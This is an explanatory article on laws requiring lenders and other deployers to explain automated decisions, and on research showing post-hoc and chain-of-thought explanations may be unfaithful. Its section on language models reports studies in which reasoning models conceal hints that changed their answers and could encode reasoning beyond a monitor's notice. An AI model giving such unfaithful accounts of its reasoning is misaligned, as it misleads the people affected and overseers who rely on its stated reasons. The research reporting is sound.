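# Meeting legal duties to explain AI decisions when the explanations cannot be shown to be accurate

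## What the laws require to be explained, and to whom

When an organisation uses a computer model to decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, the law in many countries gives the person concerned some right to learn why. US lenders have had to give refused borrowers a statement of reasons since the 1970s. Ana Moreau, an invented borrower in Lyon, applies to an online lender in early December 2026 for €9,000 to replace the car she drives to work. The lender refuses her in under a minute, without any employee looking at her file. Several laws entitle her to ask what counted against her, but what they entitle her to learn varies.

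The explanation the lender can give Ana depends first on the kind of model it uses. Many lenders use a scorecard that adds points for years in the same job and subtracts points for a missed payment, and they refuse applicants whose total is below a fixed number. A scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough for a person to trace how each input affected the result. An employee could work out Ana's score by hand. But her lender bought a model that takes in 300 facts about her and adds up the outputs of about two thousand small decision trees. This model is opaque because its size and form prevent anyone from following how those facts led to the refusal. The lender could print every step of the arithmetic, but that would not help much.

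The lender needs a post-hoc explanation to give reasons for such a model's output. A separate method produces this explanation after the fact, rather than reading it directly from the model. The most common kind is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the result. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. Another kind is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change ("with €2,000 less card debt, we would have accepted you").

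An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it represents what the model did with Ana's data, and its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a reader. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. "Too much card debt" would convince almost anyone, including Ana, even if card debt had little to do with her refusal. Faithfulness is also different from the model's accuracy, which is how well the model predicts who will repay.

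Ana might use the explanation to seek recourse, which means changing her circumstances so that a future decision goes her way. For example, she might pay down her card and apply again in spring. Or she might use it to contest the decision, arguing that the lender should reverse it because it was wrong when made, since the missed payment on her file belongs to another Moreau at her old address. An unfaithful explanation can undermine either plan by citing a debt that didn't affect the decision or by omitting the missed payment that led to it.

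### Reasons, instructions and documentation

Under the EU's AI Act, as consolidated in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one under its own authority. The software company that sold the model is the provider, the lender is the deployer, and Ana is the affected person. An "explanation" can be owed to any of three audiences, and arguments about it go wrong when they confuse them.

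Ana is owed reasons: why this decision, in her case.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, the general statute on AI systems adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that deployers, in this case the lender's staff, can interpret its output. The provider must also give them instructions for use that cover the system's intended purpose, proper use, known limits and error rates.

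The laws entitle regulators to documentation. Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up a technical file before selling it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, also requires lenders to document their procedures for judging creditworthiness and keep a record of the information they used. Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain AI Act documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, set out that route.

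A technical file may contain hundreds of pages on training data and testing but nothing about Ana. Her refusal letter would be useless to an auditor who wanted to know how the model treats a hundred thousand applicants. The lender owes Ana the reasons, but the provider knows the model, so the lender can pass on only what it can learn from the provider's instructions and tools.

### The duties to the affected person

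The table gives the trigger, the wording and the starting date of each main duty owed to someone in Ana's position.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can obtain | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 13–15 and 22 | A decision based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | "Meaningful information about the logic involved", its significance and its likely consequences; human intervention; a right to contest | 25 May 2018 |
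| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | An assessment of creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data | "A clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including its logic and risks; a review of the decision | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| EU: AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer's decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
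| US: Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Any refusal or worsening of credit, with or without a model | Specific principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered" | 1970s |
| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | Technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in a significant decision | On request, a plain-language account of the technology's logic and of how the business used its output | 1 January 2027 |
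| Colorado: Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act | An adverse outcome to which automated decision-making technology contributed | Disclosure, correction of data, reconsideration | Rules in interim draft of 6 October 2026 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act, Articles 3 and 34 | High-impact AI, which includes loan screening | An explanation of the main criteria and principles, as far as is technically and reasonably possible | 22 January 2026 |

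The GDPR duty arises at three moments. Article 13 applies when the lender collects data from Ana herself, Article 14 when it gets data about her elsewhere, say from a credit bureau, and Article 15 when she asks. Notices under Articles 13 and 14 normally go out before there is any decision, so they can describe the system only in general. A request under Article 15 can follow the refusal, and for years lawyers disputed whether even then Ana could get more than the general description. The EU's Court of Justice settled the point in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 2025, which recognised, as BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) puts it, a genuine right to an explanation of specific automated decisions. (BEUC is the umbrella group of Europe's national consumer organisations.)

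The word "solely" leaves a gap in the GDPR. Article 22 covers only solely automated decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly serious effects that nobody has meaningfully reviewed. Ana's refusal meets this definition. If an employee with the power to overrule the model had weighed her file before refusing her, Article 22 would not apply, and she would lose her strongest ground for asking about the logic. The Court's 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment narrowed this gap somewhat by treating a credit bureau's score as itself a decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

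For consumer loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive closes most of the remaining gaps. Its right to an explanation applies wherever the assessment "involves" automated processing, even if an employee signs off on the decision. Under Article 18(9), the lender must also tell Ana of the refusal without delay. If the assessment was based on automated processing, the lender must tell her so and inform her of her right to human assessment and the procedure for contesting the decision.

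National authorities have had to apply the new rules only since 20 November 2026, a date the legal news site Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported when the Directive was published. A directive binds member states, so a private lender's duty comes from the national law that implements it. France has such a law, according to Vixio's compliance tracker *Mapping EU Legislation*, which lists France, Slovakia and Denmark among the countries that have fully transposed the Directive. In a country that had missed the deadline, Ana could not simply rely on the Directive against her lender.

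Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, according to the consolidated wording in *Article 86*, a page on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The list includes hiring, education, public benefits and credit scoring; Article 86 excludes only the entry on critical infrastructure. It would therefore cover a recruiter's decision to reject a candidate after reading an AI ranking, which might fall outside the GDPR right because of the word "solely". But the third paragraph limits Article 86 to cases where no other EU law provides the right. Ana has the GDPR and the Directive, so Article 86 adds little for her. It could matter more to a mortgage applicant, to whom the Consumer Credit Directive does not apply. An essay from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues more generally that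 Article 86 is "in the shadow" of the GDPR right and that its practical effect may be limited.

### Did the Digital Omnibus postpone Article 86?

The AI Act was generally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems until it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Parliament and the Council rejected that plan in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The agreed changes appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the old deadline.

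The European Parliament and Council amended Article 113 to postpone Chapter III, Sections 1, 2 and 3, which cover the classification of systems as high-risk, the technical requirements, and the obligations of providers and deployers. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices and lifts. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, and no amendment gives it a new date. A recital to the Omnibus repeats that the general date is 2 August 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same general date, with only the Chapter III rules for high-risk systems deferred to 2027 and 2028. Article 86 therefore still applies from 2 August 2026, the date that Austria's social affairs ministry gave consumers before the Omnibus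 (Sozialministerium, 2025).

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies to any decisions yet. It covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the rule that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in the postponed Section 1. If being listed in Annex III is enough, a rejected job applicant could have invoked Article 86 since August. The other reading is that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the article cannot apply to any decision before then.

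A second provision makes the generous reading harder to defend. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in service before the Chapter III date "only if" those systems later undergo significant changes in design. Osborne Clarke's text defines "operator" to include deployers. Read literally, the provision would keep a lender that put its model into service in 2025 and never redesigns it outside Article 86 indefinitely. The recital on this grace period mostly concerns sparing providers new requirements and certification, so a court could well read the provision more narrowly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes.

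Even on the generous reading, deployers owe explanations from August 2026, but providers don't have to give them usable instructions until December 2027. The deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell people that it is using a high-risk system on them also begins in December 2027, so for sixteen months a person may have a right to an explanation but get no notice under the Act that such a system was used.

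The sanctions are also weaker than for most of the Act. Osborne Clarke's text lists the provisions whose breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The list includes the general obligations of deployers but not Article 86, so each member state decides the penalty for ignoring Ana's request. Article 86 is also not among the topics on which the Act specifically requires the Commission to write guidelines. BEUC has asked for such guidelines and wants them to require explanations even when nobody has requested one. It believes a "clear and meaningful" explanation must enable consumers to spot a possible infringement, such as biased data or missing human oversight. This ambitious reading, from a campaigning organisation, would oblige a lender to disclose far more than the factors that counted against one applicant.

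### The American and Korean duties

If Ana had applied in Ohio, her right to an explanation would not have depended on how automated the refusal was. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, apply to every refusal of credit, whether a loan officer or two thousand decision trees produced it. The lender must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of a completed application. The notice must either state the principal reasons for the refusal or tell her that she can request them. Regulation B explicitly prohibits the lender from saying only that she fell short of its internal standards or that her score was too low.

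The notice can still be very short. The official interpretations of Regulation B suggest that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and they do not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. But the stated reasons must relate to the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender must include every principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness.

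California's new rules reach beyond credit to housing, education, employment and healthcare. They resemble the GDPR in exempting decisions made by a person who understands the technology's output, weighs it with other information and has authority to change the result. Where the rules apply, a business must tell a person who asks enough about the logic to understand how the technology turned personal information into an output about them. The rules also list lending, but the state privacy act behind them exempts personal information that the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act already governs. That includes much of what a bank knows about a borrower, so in practice a Californian who is refused a loan will rely on Regulation B.

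Colorado's statute provides for disclosure, correction and reconsideration, but how much an applicant will learn depends on rules that the state's Department of Law is still drafting. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the October draft, shows why the wording of those rules matters. A rejected job applicant who is told only that the employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who is told that the record shows four months of relevant experience against a required twelve can question the record, the way the employer applied the criterion, or the inference it drew. Thornhill also wants to separate what led the system to its score from why the employer or lender chose to act on that score. These are one commenter's proposals, but the distinction between output and decision matters under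 any of these laws, since a faithful account of a score may still leave out why a lender set the threshold where it did.

Of these laws, only South Korea's AI Basic Act explicitly allows for cases where an explanation is not possible. Article 3 gives affected persons a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Article 34 requires operators of high-impact AI to plan for explaining results, as far as is technically feasible. An operator whose model nobody can explain can therefore invoke these limits. The EU and US texts contain no such limit, so a lender there cannot refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its model is too complex.

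### "Accurate" and "meaningful"

Only Regulation B, through its official interpretations, expressly requires the reasons themselves to be accurate: they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". The regulation itself calls for "specific" reasons. The other texts use different terms: "meaningful" in the GDPR, "clear and comprehensible" in the Consumer Credit Directive, "clear and meaningful" in the AI Act and in Korea, and in California an account that lets the person understand.

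Both the Directive and the AI Act contain accuracy rules, but neither has one for the explanation Ana receives. Article 18 of the Directive requires lenders to use "relevant and accurate information" about a consumer's income and expenses, which covers what goes into the model. The AI Act sets a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies.

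How much this matters is arguable. A lender that knowingly gave Ana a false reason could hardly call it meaningful, and a European court might well find that the word requires some degree of truth. The harder case is a lender that runs SHAP in good faith, sends her the four highest-ranked factors, and cannot show that they are the right four. If "meaningful" describes what an explanation does for its reader, the letter may be adequate so long as Ana can understand it and act on it. The same letter has a problem under the wording of Regulation B, because the lender has to say which facts were the principal ones, and the model considered all 300 facts about her in combinations nobody can follow. For an opaque model, that ranking comes from the post-hoc method, so the notice is accurate only if the method ranks the facts correctly.

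## Why explanations of opaque models cannot simply be checked

SHAP, LIME and counterfactual search all run the lender's model on altered copies of Ana's file and record how its output changes. They differ in how they alter the file and what they compute from the results.

### How the methods produce an explanation

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among the players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are the gap between Ana's score and the average applicant's. To find the share of her card debt, imagine taking another applicant's file and overwriting it with Ana's facts one at a time, in random order. At some point her card debt goes in and the score moves. How far it moves depends on which facts went in earlier, so SHAP averages the movement over all orders and over many starting files. Günther, Szabados and colleagues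 (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, write the share of input j as

φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

The sum runs over every group J of inputs that leaves out j, and d is the number of inputs. v(J) is the model's average output when the inputs in J take Ana's values and the rest take values from other applicants. The right-hand bracket is the change in that average when j is added to J, and the fraction is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in J come before j. The shares add up to the whole gap. With 300 inputs there are about 10⁹⁰ such groups, so the software estimates the sum or uses the model's structure to simplify the calculation.

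LIME is a cruder method. It generates many slightly altered copies of Ana's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum, to the outputs, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that formula are the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) describes both LIME and SHAP as simple models that predict an opaque model's behaviour in a small region around one input, and somebody has to choose the size of that region.

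Counterfactual search looks for the smallest change to Ana's file that turns the refusal into an acceptance. Finding the smallest change requires a measure of distance, so someone has to decide how many euros of card debt count for as much as a year in a job. An exact search would return the nearest accepted file. Practical software takes shortcuts, as Günther and colleagues point out, and returns an accepted file with no guarantee that it is the nearest.

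All these methods run the model on made-up people, sometimes including people who could not exist. If SHAP gives Ana's 15 years of employment to a 22-year-old, it still includes the model's output in its average. Günther and colleagues prove that this can affect the explanation, using a case where two inputs are always equal. Two models can make the same predictions for every real file and still get different SHAP values, because those values also depend on the models' outputs when the two inputs differ, which never happens in real files.

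### A notice that leaves out the largest effects

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that a lender might use to turn such numbers into an adverse action notice. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed the procedure, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that a borrower would recognise, compares the borrower with the reference profile of an approved applicant, and uses the Shapley formula to divide the difference in score among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the principal reasons.

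Their example is a small invented model whose output is the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds that the borrower will not repay), so a higher score means a higher risk. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's credit limit) add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. Delinquency, or late payment, adds 3 whatever else is in the file. Recent inquiries from other lenders add 2.5.

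The short history adds the full 4 to the log-odds in the half of all orders where it goes in after the high utilisation, and nothing in the other half. Its Shapley share is therefore 2, as is utilisation's by the same reasoning. A notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, which divides the odds of default by about 55, while correcting the delinquency would divide them by only about 20. If the credit bureau has recorded the utilisation wrongly, the notice gives the borrower no reason to check it.

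The Shapley ranking can be defended, because fixing both named factors would lower the borrower's score by 5.5, while fixing both omitted factors would lower it by only 4. Once one omitted factor is fixed, fixing the other adds nothing. Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone can also go badly wrong. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking makes neither factor seem to matter.

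The official interpretations of Regulation B do not specify which ranking makes a reason "principal". They give two sample methods, which both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and they allow others. Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference profile close to the approval threshold suits this setting, because the notice explains why the lender refused credit when it might have approved it. The Wells Fargo researchers' illustration used a stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile of each input.

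The whole model in this example fits into three sentences and its Shapley shares are exact, but two different notices are still defensible because its factors interact. In a scorecard that only adds and subtracts points, a factor's Shapley share equals the effect of correcting that factor alone. Ana's lender uses two thousand decision trees, and nobody has listed the interactions in them.

### Measuring faithfulness

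A lender may not be able to settle the matter by measuring which explanation is more faithful, because the many measures researchers have proposed can contradict one another. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for three common measures, all of which alter the input and record the change in the score.

Infidelity measures the error when attribution numbers are used to predict changes in a model's score. If an explanation attributes 3 points of the score to card debt, removing the card debt should lower the score by 3. Infidelity is the average of (predicted change − actual change)² over many alterations to the input, so lower values are better.

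Sufficiency is the model's original score minus its score when only the inputs that the explanation ranks highest are kept and the rest are blanked out. A low value means that those inputs were almost enough to produce the decision by themselves.

Comprehensiveness removes the named inputs and keeps everything else. It also equals the original score minus the remaining score, but here a high value is good because it means the decision depended on those inputs.

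The proof uses a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three competing explanations each list two inputs as the most important.

| Shares given to inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Inputs named | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
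| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one measure. The one that perfectly predicts the effect of removing each single input does worst on the other two, because inputs 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, and the score is still 6 without them.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be right about the model, but a list of factors is ambiguous. It could mean that the factors were enough for a refusal, that the refusal depended on them, or that they contributed most to it. Someone has to specify which meaning is intended before anyone can test the explanation. This seems right, and it is a reason to distrust a lender that reports a single faithfulness score, since the lender may have picked the measure on which its explanations do best.

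Testing a model's accuracy will not show whether its explanations are accurate either. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model on a collection of 11,000 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights to identify which articles the applicants had invoked. They then retrained it with an added penalty meant to reduce stereotyping. The penalty barely changed the model's accuracy or the disparities between groups, but the sufficiency of its SHAP explanations got worse in all five training runs. A control penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. A provider that tracked only the error rate, which the AI Act requires in the instructions for use, would have missed the change.

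### What an explanation lets its reader rule out

Suppose Ana's letter contained her SHAP values with no estimation error. Günther and colleagues ask what she would then know about the model that she had not learned from the refusal alone.

Their definition compares two sets of models. Ana starts with some background knowledge, for instance that the model is a decision tree. The refusal narrows the candidates to set A, the trees that give her the same score. The explanation narrows them further to set B, the trees that give her that score and would also yield this explanation. Now draw a random sample S of other applicants and list every pattern of outputs that the trees in each set could produce for them. The explanation is informative if, with a probability above zero, set B cannot produce every pattern that set A can:

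Pr( B restricted to S ⊊ A restricted to S ) > 0

If B can match A no matter how many applicants one draws, Ana has learned nothing from the explanation about how the model treats anyone else. An explanation only has to rule out a single pattern to be informative in this sense, but the standard methods fail to do even that when the class of possible models is rich.

The gradient, the rate at which the score changes as each input changes slightly, shows why. If Ana knows that the model is a straight-line formula, the gradient at her file determines the whole formula. But if the line has wiggles too small to affect any score noticeably, the gradient at her file could be anything, and it no longer constrains the score even a short distance away.

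Ana's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for files that share at least one exact value with hers, although SHAP looks more robust because it draws on outputs from all over the data. A deep enough tree can give each sampled applicant any score, inside a tiny box that contains no file sharing an exact value with Ana's, without changing her SHAP values.

An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule, such as "95% of applicants with income under €1,900 and card debt over €5,000 are refused". The rule allows exceptions in the other 5% of cases, and a deep decision tree can place them on whichever applicants happen to be in the sample. A counterfactual gives the decision on one invented application and no information about similar ones.

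| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function, or any polynomial | Slopes have a known limit and change only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit, or the counterfactual is provably the nearest |

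The nearest possible counterfactual is informative because it guarantees that every file closer to Ana's would also be refused. An ordinary counterfactual also becomes informative if the score cannot change faster than a known rate and the letter states the counterfactual's own score. When an explanation is informative only because of a limit on the model, the reader has to know that limit. Collecting more letters does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations (for anchors, provided the rules do not overlap).

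Ana's lender uses a model of limited complexity. If each of its two thousand trees has a depth of six, their sum is equivalent to a single tree of depth 12,000 at most, and SHAP counts as informative for trees of known depth. This offers little reassurance, because the proof guarantees a difference only for samples of around 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ applicants, and the definition does not measure how much an explanation rules out. Günther and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

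Two other features of the theorems limit their force. They assume that inputs vary continuously, so that two applicants almost never share an exact value, but real credit files contain many yes-or-no entries. They also require certainty. Ana may have good reason to expect the model to behave sensibly for files close to hers, even though she cannot rule out that it doesn't. So an explanation cannot by itself justify conclusions about other cases, but those conclusions may still be true most of the time. Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as a useful heuristic for debugging and exploring data, but object to their use where recipients expect something reliable, especially in safety-critical and legal settings.

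### When two methods give different reasons

A cautious lender could run several explanation methods and see whether they agree. Krishna and colleagues tried this in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2024). According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), they compared six methods on four benchmarks and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. (A value of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relation.) *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that LIME, a version of SHAP and a gradient-based method called Integrated Gradients frequently contradicted one another. Krishna's team also interviewed data scientists, who regularly met such conflicts in their work and, according to *XALIGN* (2026), had no streamlined way to understand them.

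Theoretical work also casts doubt on explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau and colleagues, 2024) showed that attributions often fail as tests of what a model does, according to Günther and colleagues' summary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* states that no attribution method can combine completeness (the shares add up to the whole), linearity (the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares) and a criterion of faithfulness. SHAP has the first two properties, so by this result it cannot meet the third. Newer theorems from Günther's group extend the doubt to anchors and counterfactuals, and identify conditions under which it does not apply.

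Later work explains part of the disagreement. Many of the methods compute different quantities, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that it would be strange if they agreed. On this view, disagreement is worrying when one method gives different rankings on different runs with the same settings. *GRANITE* (2026) traces conflicts to differences in how methods fill in missing inputs and handle interactions, and offers a way to find regions of the data where explanations agree.

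This is a fair answer to the charge that the methods are broken, but it is less help to a lender, which has to send one letter and needs a reason to prefer one quantity to another. Attributions can also change with the model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) keeps SHAP fixed, varies the model, and finds that models that agree in their predictions still disagree in their attributions. Two lenders could refuse Ana using equally accurate models and send her different reasons, each the correct SHAP output for that lender's model.

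All of this assumes good faith, and a provider acting in bad faith can make a biased model yield harmless-looking explanations.

### Language models that state their own reasons

A lender could instead give Ana's file to a large language model, which would write an explanation with its decision. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, produce a long text called a chain of thought and then a final answer. The lender would get a refusal and a fluent argument for it without needing SHAP. But the model generates that argument the way it generates any other text, and the argument may not describe what produced the refusal.

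Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested this in 2025. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the experiment and repeats it on other models. Anthropic's researchers took multiple-choice questions from two standard test sets and added one of six kinds of hint, such as an expert's opinion, the model's own supposed earlier answer or a leaked answer key. If a model switched to the suggested answer when the hint was added, the hint had evidently caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Because they had planted it themselves, they knew part of the true explanation for the model's answer, which nobody knows for Ana's refusal.

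Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of those cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests as possible reasons that the hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and that the grading counted more things as acknowledgement. Even on the same answers, one grading method rated 69.7% of the explanations faithful and another rated 82.6%. These percentages depend on how faithfulness is measured, much as infidelity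 and sufficiency scores do for SHAP.

Where the acknowledgement appears may matter more to an affected person than how often. In a rough keyword count, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A lender that based its letter on the final answer would leave out much of what the chain of thought disclosed.

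Hint tests also lose their value as models improve, because abler models stop falling for the hints. Mayne and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of patients, employees, bank customers and the like, and asked for a yes-or-no judgement with reasons. Other language models then had to predict the judgement on a similar case that differed in one or two details, first without the reasons and then with them. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the reasons deliver:

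(accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without the reasons and 80% with them, the score is about 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped the observers more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some access to its own workings that an outsider lacks.

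This is the best evidence so far that stated reasons carry real information, and it tests the kind of probable inference that the theorems of Günther's group do not cover. But the same experiment found that 5 to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every observer to the wrong prediction. The rate was around 7% for the strongest models. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle against active intervention, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes. When the task was predicting income, misleading explanations were most common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, while changes of sex or race made no difference. That pattern is more consistent with a model having difficulty describing its main criteria than with one hiding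 a bias. Still, a one-in-fourteen chance of being thoroughly misled is high for a person who receives a single letter, and nothing in the letter would show whether its explanation was misleading.

It is still doubtful whether the newest models' chains of thought are faithful. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish several ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer and then compose a justification. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, but produce words that do not reflect that computation. Or it may encode its reasoning in word choices that a human reader would not notice. Each failure needs its own test, and no leading developer publishes results from a full set. Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, show some unfaithful reasoning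 throughout, with an improving trend in its more powerful models. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the stated reasoning of this model, released in September 2026, is less likely to include incriminating information than its predecessor's.

Studies cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) have found that a model's stated reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the task right. That is reassuring for a long calculation, but less so for a decision on a short loan application, which a capable model could probably make without writing out its reasoning.

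### Wrong, unverified and uncheckable explanations

An explanation can fail Ana in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

An explanation can be shown to be wrong. A letter that cites an applicant's postcode is wrong if the model never receives the postcode. A chain of thought that presents an answer as the result of careful calculation is wrong if removing a planted hint changes the answer. A lender that finds such a fault by testing has no excuse for sending the letter.

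The accuracy of a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model is usually unknown. A lender, for example, has no independent record of the true reasons to compare with SHAP's top four, and the available measures can rank different lists highest. Further testing can reduce the doubt only once the lender has decided what counts as a "principal" reason.

An explanation can also be accurate even though Ana cannot check it. A lender with a scorecard can read her reasons from the points table and be sure of them. Ana has only the letter. She cannot see the table or run her file again with less debt, so she cannot tell a true reason from a plausible false one. Switching to an interpretable model removes the lender's doubt but not hers, unless the lender also gives her the scorecard or someone with access, such as an auditor, checks the reasons on her behalf. She can check the information about herself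 without help. She knows that the missed payment belongs to another Moreau, but she can use that knowledge only if the letter mentions the payment.

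## The view that an explanation need only serve its purpose

Ana's lender cannot trace how the model's two thousand decision trees processed her file, but it can change one figure, run the model again and see whether the refusal becomes an acceptance. If it does, the sentence "with €2,000 less card debt, we would have accepted you" is true of that model, and anyone with access to the model can confirm it. On one view of the law, the lender owes Ana only a true statement that she can act on. Under this view, she has no claim to a description of the computation or a definitive ranking of its 300 inputs, because neither would help her.

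A false reason is useless to Ana, whether she wants recourse or wants to contest the refusal. Defenders of this view can therefore accept that whatever the lender tells her must be true, and they need not permit letters that are merely plausible. They deny that the explanation must also be complete, or the only true account available.

### The comparison with human decision-makers

If a loan officer had refused Ana, she would have asked why and heard something like "your income is too irregular for these repayments". She would not have asked what happened in the officer's brain. People justify their actions by citing beliefs and aims, and others can dispute an action at that level. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued that explanations of automated decisions should aim at the same level, and that rules requiring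 disclosure of a model's inner workings risk holding it to a standard that no human decision-maker meets.

People often misreport their own reasons. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent may just as sincerely report a concern about income. Lending law has accepted explanations from loan officers for decades despite this risk, and Regulation B applies the same rule to officers and models.

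The comparison with human officers is a good argument against requiring an explanation of the whole computation, but a weaker one against requiring testing. A lender cannot give an officer the same file a thousand times with one detail changed, because the officer would remember it, but it can run this test on a model overnight. When a stricter check takes so little effort, human failings are a poor reason to skip it. A fault in a model can also affect everyone who applies, not just the applicants a single prejudiced officer would handle.

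In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argued that the right rests on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests to an institution that has power over them and to further those interests within it. This includes seeking future recourse and contesting wrong past decisions. On this account, the value of an explanation depends on what the person who receives it can do with it. The account does not support comforting but false explanations, because a person who relies on a false reason will argue their case badly.

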